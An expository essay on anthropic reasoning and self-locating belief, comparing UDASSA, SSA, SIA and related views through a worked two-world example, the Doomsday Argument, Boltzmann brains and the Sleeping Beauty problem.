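UDASSA gives more weight to places that are easier to describe, and people are hard to describe in the language of physics. A program that simulates particles already contains the definition of an electron, so a locator that reads out the state of one particular electron can be fairly short. A locator for what a person sees also has to define eyes and nerves, or something equivalent. A predictor that went by length alone should therefore expect, before considering its record, to be something like an electron.

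Almost every simple locator of this kind fails to reproduce the record, because nothing an electron goes through looks like video footage. Those locators drop out of the sum, so forecasts depend only on the pairs that remain. I think no theory of prediction has to explain every feature of a record in advance.

This makes the objection less serious for forecasting, but it still counts against UDASSA as an account of what sort of thing one should expect to be. Rival rules treat the predictor as a random draw from all observers, which avoids the difficulty only by assuming that the predictor is an observer.

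It isn't clear that this assumption is justified. Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, doubts that "observer" is a well-defined physical category. He asks whether it includes two mirrors facing each other, an arrow that points at itself, or a particle detector. He also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks it is hard to justify reasoning as if one were a random intelligent observer unless souls wait for God to choose their bodies. Tomasik considers counting pieces of physics instead, which he thinks would solve most of the puzzles but may lead to solipsism when combined with Solomonoff's probabilities.

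The record can be hard to define. The bits from Hutter's camera pass through a sensor and a cable before they reach a disk, and a locator could read them at any of these points. The streams at these points are identical until the disk fills up or someone cuts the cable. A person's record is even harder to define. Hutter notes that most people don't have photographic memories, and suggests either recording their nerve signals from birth or allowing for uncertain memories. Tomasik imagines two people, Bob and Joe, whose perceptions differ only by a little yellow duck in the corner of Bob's eye. Bob's visual cortex registers the duck, but none of his higher thoughts do. Tomasik is inclined to say that Bob and Joe can't tell themselves apart at that moment, but a locator that reads the visual cortex would give them different records.

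All these estimates also assume that nobody in the simulated world has deliberately made certain places easy to describe, as intelligent inhabitants might.

### Starting from the observer

Hutter begins with a world and then looks for the observer in it. Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, begins with the observer's state and does not assume an external world. This state is a finite string of bits that represents everything in the observer's memory, conscious or not, together with their current observations. An observer in state *x* moves next to *x*0 or *x*1, with the probabilities that Solomonoff induction assigns, adjusted to add up to one.

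Müller regards these as real chances, not as anyone's beliefs. An insect at the edge of a table has a large chance of falling next, even if it is too simple to believe anything. He deals with the problem of choosing a machine by counting as the theory's predictions only those that hold for every universal machine.

Some predictions do pass this test. Suppose a computer can check whether a state has a certain property, and a state with the property can always keep it for another step. Müller proves that if the property has held at every step so far, the chance that it will hold at the next step approaches one as the record grows. The chance approaches one sooner for a simple property, such as "the last bit is a 1", than for a complicated one, such as "the last bit is a 1 up to step *N* and a 0 after that", where *N* is a huge number with no short description.

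His main theorem concerns whole systems of laws. Let μ be a computable rule that gives the probability of each next bit, and let *K*(μ) be the length of the shortest program that makes the machine produce bits according to μ. Then

$$\Pr\big[\,P(b \mid x_1 \ldots x_n) - \mu(b \mid x_1 \ldots x_n) \to 0\,\big] \;\ge\; 2^{-K(\mu)}$$

The left side is the probability that the observer's chances for the next bit *b* come to match those of μ in the long run. A simple rule can have complex results. A fair coin has a very short program, for example, but a typical series of tosses can't be compressed.

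Müller identifies the external world with the computation that produces μ. This computation begins in a simple state and becomes more complicated, and it usually contains much more than the observer's own bits. Modeling it helps observers predict what will happen to them, and they may call it their universe and its initial state the Big Bang. Müller's locator function, which corresponds to Hutter's *s*, extracts the observer's state from the computation. Both the world and the locator function are consequences of the theory, and both are useful for predicting what the observer will see.

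In the same construction, a second locator function can read out the state of another person, Bob. Bob's next observation then has two sets of chances. One comes from the laws of the world in which Alice meets him, and the other from applying Solomonoff induction to Bob's own state. Müller proves that the two converge as Bob's record grows, with probability one according to the laws of Alice's world. The proof requires that Bob never forgets anything and that new bits keep arriving. Where the two differ, what Alice sees happen to Bob might be very unlikely from Bob's own point of view.

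How much of the familiar world this recovers is debatable. The theorem guarantees only a minimum probability, and for a rule as long as Hutter's lower guess for physics, about 16,000 bits, that minimum is 2^(−16,000). An endless stream of 1s has a far shorter program and so a far higher minimum. The theorem helps explain why an observer might find simple laws, but it gives no reason to expect a world as rich as this one. Müller also says he doesn't know whether the chances are certain to converge to some computable rule. His observers never forget anything, because each new state adds a bit to the old one. He acknowledges this defect and hopes to remove it in a later version.

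In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller (2025) holds that an observer with several identical copies is the pattern they all share, not one of the copies, unsure which it is. On this view, a predictor with the record 0110 is not at B1, B2 or B3 in particular, and it makes no sense to ask which place is its own. The only real question is what it will observe next, and the answer depends on its state alone.

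This removes the choice among places but doesn't produce a forecast for world B. Depending on the machine chosen, a 1 after 0110 can have almost any probability between zero and one. Müller counts only the predictions on which all machines agree, so his theory makes no definite prediction after four symbols. Locators also return in the long run. Müller notes that an observer is likely to find themselves in a world only if both the world and their place in it are simple, because one program has to produce both.

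## Dividing probability among places that match

A predictor that finds its record in three places needs a rule for dividing its belief among them. In *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, Bostrom (2002) argues that astronomers too need such a rule whenever they test a theory of a very large universe.

Bostrom's argument begins with black holes, which emit matter at random as they evaporate. A given black hole has a minute chance of emitting a human brain in some particular state, such as that of a person who has just read a thermometer. In a universe with infinitely many black holes, this happens somewhere with probability one. Bostrom calls a world big if it is so large and random that every possible human observation very probably occurs in it.

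Two theories could both describe a big world but differ on the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Under one, it is about 2.7 kelvin, which is what astronomers measure, and under the other it is 3.1 kelvin. The likelihood that someone somewhere observes 2.7 kelvin is about 1 under both theories, so by Bayes's rule that fact leaves the odds between them unchanged. The same would be true of any other measurement, so once astronomers had established that the world is big, they could learn nothing more from their telescopes. Bostrom considers this absurd and looks for the mistake.

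Random processes can produce a brain, a working instrument for it to read, and suitable surroundings for the instrument to measure. A big world therefore contains accurate observations of every kind alongside the illusions, so insisting that our observations are accurate doesn't help. Bostrom makes a possible exception for very large things such as superclusters of galaxies, which may not be able to form by chance.

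His solution is to use more specific evidence. Astronomers know that *they* observe 2.7 kelvin, not just that someone does. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that each theory implies a trillion observers who measure the temperature, and that a thousand of them get a freak result. If an astronomer reasons as if she were drawn at random from the trillion, her probability of reading 2.7 is almost 1 under the 2.7 theory and at most one in a billion under the 3.1 theory. The measurement then favours the 2.7 theory by about a billion to one or more, as astronomers assume it does. But neither theory implies that anyone is a random draw, so that assumption comes from outside the physics, and other assumptions are possible.

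### One record, four forecasts

Worlds A and B each have a prior of 1/2. A 1 follows the record at A1 and B1, and a 0 follows it at B2 and B3. The forecast in this case depends on the choice of assumption.

If the predictor takes its evidence to be that someone has this record, the probability of A stays at 1/2. This doesn't determine how to divide B's half among its three places, but with an equal split the probability of a 1 is again 2/3.

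Under Bostrom's Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class, the set of observers among whom they count themselves. If the class includes everyone in the world in question, the likelihood of having the record is 1/2 in A, where one of two observers has it, and 1/4 in B, where three of twelve do. The probability of A rises to 2/3, and the probability of a 1 is 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 7/9.

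Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from all possible observers, including those in worlds that may not be real. A more populous world has more chances of containing you, so the predictor multiplies each world's prior by its population and then applies SSA. This gives 1/2 × 2 × 1/2 = 1/2 for A and 1/2 × 12 × 1/4 = 3/2 for B. The populations cancel, so SIA counts every matching place equally. A has one match and B has three, so the probability of A falls to 1/4 and the probability of a 1 is 1/2.

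Finally, the predictor can use locator weights, as in UDASSA. Suppose that the two world programs are equally long and that it takes 3 bits to specify A1, 2 bits for B2, and 5 bits each for B1 and B3. A1 then has a weight of 1/8, and the matching places in B have a combined weight of 1/4 + 1/32 + 1/32 = 5/16. The total is 14/32, so the probability of A is 2/7. A 1 comes next at A1 and B1, which have a combined weight of 5/32, so the probability of a 1 is 5/14.

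| Rule | Weight of matches in A | Weight of matches in B | Probability of A | Probability of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has this record | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SSA, all observers | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 7/9 |
| SIA | 1 | 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Locator weights | 1/8 | 5/16 | 2/7 | 5/14 |

Every row has the same record, priors over worlds and finished simulations. The predictor can't find out which row is right by waiting for the next symbol, either. A 0 would rule out A under every rule, and a 1 would raise A's probability to 3/4, 6/7, 1/2 or 4/5, depending on the rule.

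Repeating the experiment wouldn't settle the matter, because the results can be counted in two ways. In a hundred runs of A and a hundred runs of B, the record appears a hundred times in A and three hundred times in B. A quarter of the observers with the record are therefore in A, which agrees with SIA, but half of the runs that contain the record are runs of A. According to *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024), neither long-run frequencies nor betting arguments give a clear answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem either.

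### Doomsday and the choice of reference class

SSA restores the test of the background temperature, but it also leads to the Doomsday Argument, which concerns the number of people who will ever live. About 109 billion humans have been born so far. Suppose that, before you consider your birth rank, the final total is equally likely to be 200 billion or 200 trillion. If you are a random draw from all humans who will ever live, your chance of having your particular rank is one in 200 billion if the total is smaller and one in 200 trillion if it is larger. Learning your rank therefore favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1.

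Lacki (2021) works out a more general version in *The Noonday Argument*. He starts with a prior proportional to 1/*N* for a final population of *N*, and finds that the probability that at least *N* people will ever live is roughly the number born so far divided by *N*. The probability that at least ten trillion people will ever live is then about 1 per cent.

The popular form of the argument relies on a feeling that it would be strange to live very near the beginning or end of history. Lacki parodies this with a teacher who reasons that it would be just as strange to live very near the middle. The teacher concludes with 95 per cent confidence that the number of people yet to be born is not between 98 and 119 billion, though it may be zero or countless trillions. The Bayesian version relies instead on the fact that any particular rank becomes less probable as the population grows. Lacki points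 out that the same penalty applies to anything that adds observers unlike oneself, including aliens, galactic civilisations and infinite universes. He argues that SSA with an unrestricted reference class therefore leads to solipsism, the belief that nobody else exists. Even if astronomers reported a galaxy-spanning society, someone reasoning this way should sooner conclude that scientists had conspired to fake the data, because the penalty can exceed a factor of 10^40.

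Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) notice the same tendency in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* but are less worried by it. They imagine running a simulation in which beings may or may not arise, choosing one at random if any do, and reading its details. For A and B, this procedure gives the same answer as SSA over all observers. They then apply it to Alice, who was born in Wales and has spent her life in a jail cell without learning the population of any country. If she starts by treating every possible Welsh share of the combined population of Wales and the United States as equally likely, taking her birthplace into account raises her probability that Wales is the larger country from 1/2 to 3/4. Solipsism is likewise the best fit for the fact of being a conscious human, but they consider this only weak evidence for it. The size of the shift depends on the prior as well as on SSA.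 Alice began with a wide range of possible shares, whereas the Doomsday Argument compares populations that differ by a factor of 1,000 or far more.

A common response to the Doomsday Argument is to restrict the reference class. A chapter of Bostrom's book on the subject, *Observation Selection Theory*, does this by applying SSA to observer-moments, which are brief stretches of an observer's life, instead of to whole observers. Its test case is a machine that tosses a fair coin. On tails, it creates one person, who has a black beard. On heads, it creates two people, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. Everyone it creates spends an hour in the dark, unable to see their own beard, and then an hour in the light.

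Counting one moment per person per hour, there are two moments on tails and four on heads, and either way a black beard is seen in exactly one of them. If all these moments belong to one reference class, the likelihood of seeing a black beard is 1/2 on tails and 1/4 on heads, so a person who sees one should give heads a probability of 1/3. Like the Doomsday argument, this shifts probability towards the outcome with fewer people. But someone who has seen a black beard knows more than someone in the dark, and under the chapter's approach they may use a reference class that contains only moments like their own. The likelihood is then 1 on both outcomes, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

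If this remedy narrows the class to observers with exactly your record, everyone in it observes what you observe, and the problem of big worlds returns. To test the 2.7 theory and also escape the Doomsday Argument, an astronomer needs a class that includes people who read 3.1 but leaves out people of the far future. Some classes do both, but so far the main reason for choosing them is that they give acceptable results. According to the chapter, rational people may choose different classes.

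Brewer and colleagues claim that the choice of class doesn't affect any substantive conclusion as long as the class is large enough. Enlarging the class multiplies the likelihood by the old class's share of the new one. If that share has no bearing on the question, the extra factor makes no difference. They offer intuitive arguments for the claim and leave a formal theory for later. The claim doesn't hold for A and B, because the world programs fix all the shares. Suppose A also contains two animals, B contains none, and the predictor decides to count animals as observers. A's likelihood falls from 1/2 to 1/4, the same as B's, and its probability drops from 2/3 to 1/2.

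### The Presumptuous Philosopher

SIA avoids these difficulties. The size of the reference class cancels out, provided that the class includes everyone with the record. The Doomsday Argument cancels out too, because the long history starts with 1,000 times more weight and loses that advantage when you learn your birth rank. Lacki doubts that anyone starts out believing that a galactic future is 10^20 times more likely than extinction in 2100 and then becomes undecided on learning what year it is.

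The best-known objection to SIA is Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher story. In the version in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (Burock, 2025), physicists have two theories that fit all the evidence equally well. One implies that the universe contains a trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion trillion. A philosopher says that the larger universe is a trillion times more likely, so there is nothing left to dispute. If one of the theories implied infinitely many observers like us, SIA would make that theory certain before anyone did an experiment.

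Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, argues that SIA is still better than SSA and that its supporters should consider accepting this result. SSA can be presumptuous too, which supports his view. Lacki observes that a believer in the Doomsday Argument also becomes extremely confident about distant places without looking at them, but in the opposite direction.

Burock thinks the story has nothing special to do with observers, and compares it with ordinary sampling problems. Suppose the gaps between buses are 8 or 16 minutes, equally often, and you arrive at the stop at a random time. The longer gaps take up twice as much of the day, so you have a 2/3 chance of arriving in one. Your expected wait is therefore 6 minutes 40 seconds, rather than half the average gap, which is 6 minutes. In the same way, if a forest contains a pack of 5 wolves and a pack of 10, a wolf you happen to see is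 twice as likely to come from the larger pack.

Now suppose that the forest contains only one pack, which has either 5 wolves or 10, and that someone will show you a wolf in either case. You learn nothing about the size of the pack from seeing it. Burock thinks the two theories of the universe are like this, because only one of the universes is real and either one would contain observers. He adds that nobody would accept the presence of a marble in the room as settling a dispute between two theories about how many marbles the universe contains.

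A defender of SIA can reply that the comparison assumes what is in dispute, because it treats your own existence as guaranteed, like the promised sighting of a wolf. If your existence depended on chance, and each additional observer was another chance for you to exist, then your existence favours the larger universe, just as an unplanned sighting would favour the larger pack.

### Is your own existence evidence?

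Katja Grace's essay *Your existence is informative* describes a case in which you know how many planets there are but not whether life arises easily on them, and you observe that your own planet has life. An associate of Grace's thought you should treat this observation as the information that some planet has life, but Grace disagrees.

As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 planets, each with a 90 per cent chance of having life if life arises easily and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't. Both hypotheses start with a probability of 1/2. At least one planet is almost certain to have life under either hypothesis, so learning that one does barely changes these probabilities. But if you picked a planet in advance and then learned that it has life, the likelihoods would be 0.9 and 0.1, and your probability that life arises easily would rise to 0.9.

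The planets in the model have no distinguishing features, so you couldn't have picked out yours in advance, and it is unclear which planet in another possible world counts as "this planet". Grace considers a definition on which "this planet" refers to a planet with life in every world that has one. "This planet has life" then rules out only the worlds with no life, just as "some planet has life" does. But on that definition you can't be sure that you are on "this planet", since you might be on one of the others. Grace concludes that you must either accept that other people might have existed without you, or define yourself as something that always exists and then wonder whether you are that thing. In both cases, you learn more from observing that you are alive than from finding out that someone is.

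A reader of the essay objected that if you weren't alive you wouldn't be observing anything. When you read a thermometer, you could have seen a different number, but nobody ever observes their own absence. Grace argues against the view that an observation counts only when it rules out whole worlds, a view Radford Neal has developed into a rule of his own. That argument doesn't fully answer the objection, and it isn't an argument for SIA in particular. Whether to give any prior probability to not existing is a separate question. Under SIA you do, so finding that you exist tells you something new, but under SSA you start by assuming you are one of the actual observers, so it doesn't. No record could decide between these starting points, because every record belongs to someone who exists.

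### Duplicates of unequal weight

Locator weights need no reference class, and they also limit how strongly a presumptuous philosopher can favor a larger world. If no locator is the beginning of another, the locator weights within a world add up to at most 1, so the weights of the matching places in B can't total more than 1, however many places there are. The weight of A1 is 1/8, so B can gain at most an 8 to 1 advantage over A. This limit may not help much for realistic worlds. If the only matching place in the smaller world took 75 bits to specify, the larger world could still gain an advantage of 2^75, or about 4 × 10^22, to one.

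The weights also remain finite when a world contains infinitely many copies of the record, which is impossible with equal shares. But they make some duplicates much more likely than others. B2 and B3 have the same record and will both see a 0 next, yet the predictor must assign eight times as much probability to being at B2 as at B3, just because B2 takes three fewer bits to describe. This difference corresponds to nothing in either observer's experience, and a different universal machine could reverse it.

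Bets make the problem clearer. Suppose the predictor learns that it is in B, which gives B2 a probability of 8/10 and B1 and B3 1/10 each. Someone offers each of the three observers a bet that pays £1 to an observer at B2 and costs an observer anywhere else £3. Each calculates an expected gain of 20p and accepts. Together they lose £5 every time the experiment is run.

In an infinite world, some copies must get more weight than others, but this doesn't justify unequal weights when there are only three copies. Some supporters of UDASSA say the weights measure how much they care about each copy, not how likely they are to be that copy. The bet is then not a mistake, since they care more about the winner. But it seems strange to care eight times as much about a person because their address is short.

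People also disagree about whether Solomonoff induction gives more weight to a world with more copies of the predictor. Suppose two worlds are equally simple, but one contains a single copy and the other contains 1,024. If the locator lists a world's observers of the right kind and picks one, picking from the longer list takes ten extra bits. Each of the 1,024 copies then gets 1/1,024 of the single copy's weight, so the two worlds have equal total weight. If the locator instead gives coordinates, and the worlds are the same size, locating each copy takes as many bits as locating the single one. The world with 1,024 copies then gets 1,024 times the weight, as it would under SIA. But if that world has more copies only because it is 1,024 times larger, the coordinates need ten more bits, and the two worlds again have equal weight.

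Some have suggested a compromise in which low positions on the list take fewer bits than high ones. If the copy at position *n* took log₂ *n* bits, its weight would be 1/*n*, and a trillion copies would together have about 28 times the weight of one. But a code this short doesn't mark where each position ends, and the total weight would grow without limit as the list got longer. Once the code marks the endings, the total can't exceed 1, and additional copies soon add almost nothing.

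Solomonoff induction includes locators of all these kinds, and the shortest have the most influence. Which are shortest depends on the world and the machine, and there is no general method for finding out. Nobody has written these programs, so any claim that Solomonoff induction supports SIA or SSA is a guess about their lengths.

### Are we typical?

SSA is one version of a broader assumption in cosmology, that humans are typical of some class of observers. In *Are We Typical?*, Hartle and Srednicki (2007) consider a theory on which intelligent beings live in the atmosphere of Jupiter. Jupiter is much larger than Earth, so the theory implies that these jovians far outnumber humans. It would be absurd to reject the theory because it makes humans untypical of the solar system's inhabitants.

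Yet SSA would count heavily against the theory. With *H* humans and *J* jovians, a random draw gives a human with probability *H*/(*H* + *J*), which is small if there are many jovians. Hartle and Srednicki call the use of this factor the selection fallacy. The factor would be correct if someone had picked an intelligent being from the solar system at random and found a human, but nobody has. They note that they are both human, and that squaring the factor for that reason would clearly be wrong. Humans would have noticed that they exist and called themselves humans whatever lived on Jupiter.

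They use the likelihood that at least one instance of our data exists, which is the rule in the first row of the table above. They illustrate it with a universe that goes through *N* cycles, each either red or blue, with a probability *p* that observers exist in any given cycle. If *R* of the cycles are red, the probability that someone observes red is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{R}$$

Suppose that one theory says all 100 cycles are red, another says only ten are, and you observe red. If *p* is one in 10,000, the all-red theory is about ten times more likely to produce this observation, and its probability rises from 1/2 to about 0.91. If *p* is 1/2, both theories make the observation almost certain, and the probability hardly changes. The test therefore fails when observers are common, which is Bostrom's problem again. Hartle and Srednicki accept this. They hold that our data can't distinguish between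 theories that each make it certain those data exist somewhere, however many copies there are.

Page (2007), in *Typicality Defended*, agrees that no random process selected us but thinks we should calculate as though one had. He wants the probabilities that each theory assigns to all possible observations to add up to one. The probability that someone observes red doesn't meet this standard, because in a universe with many observers, "someone observes red" and "someone observes blue" can both be nearly certain. Page says that once the probabilities add up to one, they already reflect how typical each observation is.

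Another reply appeals to data. According to *Apocalypse Now?* (2016), anyone can establish in a few minutes that they are a fairly ordinary human by comparing themselves with the world's population. The paper then uses a thought experiment to extend this result to observers on other worlds. The comparison with other humans is sound, but it requires data about them, and we have no such data about jovians.

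*The Observer Strikes Back* (2015) separates a prediction into a physical theory and a *xerographic distribution*. The theory describes the universe from outside and predicts what happens at every copy of our data, but it contains no notion of "us". To predict what we will see, a physicist has to add the distribution, which gives the probability that each copy is us. Physicists can then test combinations of a theory and a distribution against the data. A predictor that has simulated B also needs such a distribution, and the last three rows of the table each include one.

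Azhar's *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (2015) tests assumptions about typicality in several simple cosmological models. He finds that, for a fixed theory, assuming we are typical makes our observations more probable. He proposes inferring how typical we are from the combination of theory and typicality assumption that best predicts our observations. *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016) adds that when the theory can vary too, the best combination may not be one that assumes typicality. Azhar concludes that cosmologists can neither assume typicality nor ignore it, because it measurably affects their predictions.

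Boltzmann brains illustrate a weakness in testing combinations. They are observers that form by random fluctuation and exist only briefly. *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (2026) explains that if an expanding universe lasts for ever, a limited number of ordinary observers live near its beginning and infinitely many freak observers appear later. An observer picked at random would almost certainly be a freak. We don't seem to be freaks, which counts against such a universe if the xerographic distribution is uniform. But *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017) points out that a distribution concentrated on ordinary observers would fit the data perfectly, so we could reject the theory only if that combination had a very low prior. The paper therefore requires a uniform distribution over all observers who have our data, which is reasonable but doesn't follow from the data.

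Cosmologists still use typicality as a test. *Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality* (2025) uses it to argue against models in which Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers, and adds an objection that doesn't rely on a random draw. If most observers in a model have false memories and incoherent thoughts, someone who believes the model has reason to distrust the observations that led them to it. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes two positions. One is that you are either an ordinary observer or a Boltzmann brain and should divide your belief evenly among all those you can't distinguish from yourself. The other, which resembles Müller's view, is that asking which one you are is a category mistake.

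### Doing without a rule

Adlam thinks the search for the right distribution is misguided. In her view, only consistency constrains pure self-locating probabilities, those about which of several identical observers in the same world one is. She has two main arguments, one about what such probabilities are for and the other about where they could come from.

Bostrom imagines a dungeon in which 90 per cent of the cells are blue, and prisoners who can't see the colour of their cells bet on it. He recommends a probability of 90 per cent for blue, because then 90 per cent of the prisoners will win. Adlam replies that this is good advice for someone who wants as many prisoners as possible to win. A person with a different goal would do better with a different probability, so the right number depends on the person's goal, and rationality doesn't require any particular one. The number has no basis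 in physics either, since no physical process places a person into one of several identical observers.

An obvious objection to Adlam's view is that it makes a tiny change matter too much. If all 1,000 observers with your record see a 1 next, you can be certain of seeing a 1. If 999 of them do, it seems you should be nearly certain. Adlam discusses an argument of this form and answers that the certainty in the first case came from a fact about the world, that a 1 always follows this record, and not from a belief about which observer you are. Once there is a single exception, that statement is false, and you don't have to replace it with a probability of 0.999. This answer is consistent, but few people would want to rely on it if the thousandth observer were about to lose a hand.

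Under Adlam's position, the predictor can have good reasons for the probabilities it gives worlds A and B, but not for how it divides B's half among B1, B2 and B3. If A stays at 1/2, the predictor may give a 1 any probability between 1/2 and 1.

Adlam's criticism would considerably weaken some arguments in cosmology. If the universe contains far more Boltzmann brains than people, it would be equally permissible to think that you are probably one of them or that you aren't. Some physicists explain why the constants of nature suit life by saying that many universes exist and that observers should expect to be in a suitable one. Carter's original principle, that we can only find ourselves where observers can exist, survives the criticism. But any further claim about which of the suitable universes we should expect to see depends on a probability distribution that nobody has to accept. Adlam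 also worries that people who find such explanations satisfying may stop looking for physical ones. She thinks the Presumptuous Philosopher's mistake was using self-locating probabilities to try to settle a question of physics at all, whichever rule he used.

*Against Many Worlds* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics and extends it to the multiverse. It argues that the physical structure of the world can't supply these probabilities, and that no principle of reason can either until someone says what the probabilities are supposed to achieve. Experience can't supply them, because nothing about the world could justify expecting one's past locations to be a guide to future ones.

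If all this is right, astronomers need another way to test theories of a big world. Lacki offers one that keeps self-location out of the evidence as far as possible. He splits each theory into detailed hypotheses about what physically happens, described from the outside, and compares those. He uses facts about who or where one is to weight and combine the conclusions one would reach from different possible locations, not as direct evidence for or against a theory.

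This explains why the Doomsday Argument seems plausible and why Lacki thinks it fails. Suppose an outsider draws one name at random from a register of everyone who will ever live and gets the 109-billionth person born. This result is evidence for a short history, because a long one has more names the outsider could have drawn. But when the 109-billionth person learns their own rank, there has been no random draw. The same physical events produce that person whether history is short or long, so on Lacki's view their rank is not evidence for a short one.

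A similar argument applies to the background temperature. For any given observatory, the probability that its instruments read 2.7 is tiny if the 3.1 theory is true and close to 1 if the 2.7 theory is true. An astronomer who doesn't know which observatory they are in can therefore still favour the 2.7 theory. But the comparison requires the same observatory to exist under both theories, which is the difficulty that Grace had with "this planet". This requirement is easy to overlook when two universes differ only in temperature. A and B have different numbers of observers, and nothing in either program determines which of B's twelve corresponds to A1.

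## Whether learning one's place changes beliefs about the world

*The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs* (Titelbaum, 2008) discusses the Relevance-Limiting Thesis, a general principle that resembles Lacki's. The thesis holds that learning only self-locating information should never lead someone to change a belief that isn't self-locating.

His example is a woman alone at home, watching a film she knows by heart with the phone unplugged. As the film goes on, she learns that time has passed. But she was already certain of everything she would experience, so it seems she has no reason to change her mind about anything else. The word "only" in the thesis is important because learning the time can also give someone information about the world. A passenger on a long flight who learns that it is 6 p.m. also learns that the flight lands after 6 p.m., and she may become more confident that the airline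 will serve dinner. The thesis allows this change in belief.

If the thesis is true, a predictor can settle how probable each possible world is before working out its own place in it. The usual test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem.

### One half or one third

Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and Tuesday, and in between give her a drug that makes her forget the first waking. She knows the plan, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

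In *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, Elga (2000) argues that when Beauty wakes, her credence in heads should be 1/3. She is then in one of three situations: H1 (heads and Monday), T1 (tails and Monday) or T2 (tails and Tuesday).

1. Suppose she learned that the coin had landed tails. She would then be in T1 or T2, which feel the same to her and belong to the same possible world, so she should consider them equally likely. They must therefore have equal probability before she learns this as well.
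2. The researchers wake her on Monday in any case, so they could wait until Monday night to toss the coin. This shouldn't affect her answer, so suppose that they do wait. If she learned that it was Monday, she would be in H1 or T1, and H1 would mean that a fair coin nobody has tossed yet will land heads. That has a probability of 1/2, so H1 and T1 are equally likely.
3. All three situations are therefore equally likely and have a probability of 1/3 each. The coin landed heads only in H1.

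David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2. Titelbaum breaks Lewis's argument into three premises. On Sunday, Beauty's credence (degree of belief) in heads is 1/2. The only evidence she gains by waking is that today is Monday or Tuesday. Only new relevant evidence changes a credence, and this evidence isn't relevant to how the coin landed. Her credence therefore stays at 1/2.

Lewis's answer has a strange consequence. If H1 has probability 1/2 and the two tails situations share the rest equally, T1 and T2 have 1/4 each. When the researchers tell Beauty that it is Monday, they rule out T2, and her credence in heads becomes

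$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/4} = \frac{2}{3}$$

If the experimenters toss the coin on Monday night, Lewis's view implies that Beauty, once told it is Monday, should be 2/3 confident that a fair coin not yet tossed will land heads. Lewis accepted this, and so had to hold that learning the day gives her evidence about how the toss will come out. Neal's (2006) *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* calls the result ridiculous, since Beauty knows nothing relevant that would distinguish her from anyone else who has slept well and has to predict a coin toss.

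Bostrom avoids the consequence by keeping her credence at 1/2 both before and after the announcement.

| Position | Heads, on waking | Heads, after learning it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Elga | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Bostrom | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Elga and Lewis agree that Beauty's waking rules out no possible world, but disagree about whether it gives her another kind of evidence. Elga uses "new information" only for evidence that rules out possible worlds, and says she receives none. When she wakes, the day is relevant to how the coin landed, as it was not on Sunday, because the coin must have landed tails if today is Tuesday. Elga takes her credence in heads to be a weighted average of 1/2, which would be right if it were Monday, and 0, which would be right if it were Tuesday, so it must be below 1/2.

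Lewis can average in the same way. He gives Monday a probability of 3/4 and heads a probability of 2/3 if it is Monday, and the average is 1/2. So the two sides disagree not only about whether waking is evidence but also about how likely Beauty should think heads is once she knows it is Monday. Elga's answer to the second question is much more natural.

Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, supports a probability of 1/3 for heads with a story in which waking clearly brings evidence. Beauty has a lucid dream on Monday morning and another on Tuesday morning, whether or not the researchers will wake her that afternoon. In the dream she remembers the plan but doesn't know the day. Heads and tails are equally likely, and so are Monday and Tuesday, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 1/4. When the researchers wake her, she can rule out the combination of heads and Tuesday. Three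 equally likely cases remain, and only one has heads, so the probability of heads is 1/3.

The calculation requires Beauty to apply Bayes's rule to a belief about today. Joel Pust has objected that nobody can do this, because a belief about the present moment wasn't available at any earlier moment. Ackermans replies that "today" can refer to a whole day. It refers to the same day in the dream and in the afternoon, so Beauty can wonder in her dream about what she later learns.

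The dream makes the 1/3 answer hard to reject in this version, but people who favour 1/2 can question the comparison with the original. The dreamer might find that the researchers leave her asleep, whereas the original Beauty could never find herself asleep on a Tuesday after heads. Beauty therefore never gives that case any probability and doesn't rule it out when she wakes. Ackermans thinks the stories are analogous, but deciding whether the dream only reveals an existing uncertainty or creates a new one is close to deciding the original question.

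Peter Lewis (2010), in *Credence and self-location*, argues that Beauty's credence should be 1/2 that the coin landed heads, as one side holds, and 1/3 that it landed heads and today is Monday, as the other side holds. She is certain that if it landed heads then today is Monday, so ordinary probability theory would make the two credences equal. Lewis avoids this by denying that a claim about the world is a special kind of claim about one's place in it, so the two credences don't belong to a single distribution. A predictor that calculates the weight of a world by adding up the weights of the places in it couldn't adopt his view.

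### Credences that change predictably

If Elga is right, Beauty is 1/2 confident in heads on Sunday but certain that on Monday she will be only 1/3 confident. This conflicts with a principle that Bas van Fraassen called Reflection. It says that you should have a particular credence in a claim now if you are certain that you will have it tomorrow, and that in the meantime you will neither get new information nor suffer a lapse in reasoning or memory. The drug doesn't cause such a lapse here, because the researchers don't give it to her until after the Monday waking.

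Elga concludes that Reflection is false. Someone who counts self-locating evidence as information could keep the principle instead, since it would not apply to Sleeping Beauty's case.

Frank Arntzenius described further cases in 2003 in which Reflection seems to fail. In one, a coin toss decides whether a traveller reaches Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. If he comes by sea, the guardians will replace his memories of the voyage with memories of mountains when he arrives. He is sent through the mountains, so on the way he is certain how the coin landed. Nobody alters his memories, but once he arrives he can't tell whether they are real, and his credence falls back to 1/2. He knew on the road that his credence would fall, but this gave him no reason to doubt that he was looking at mountains.

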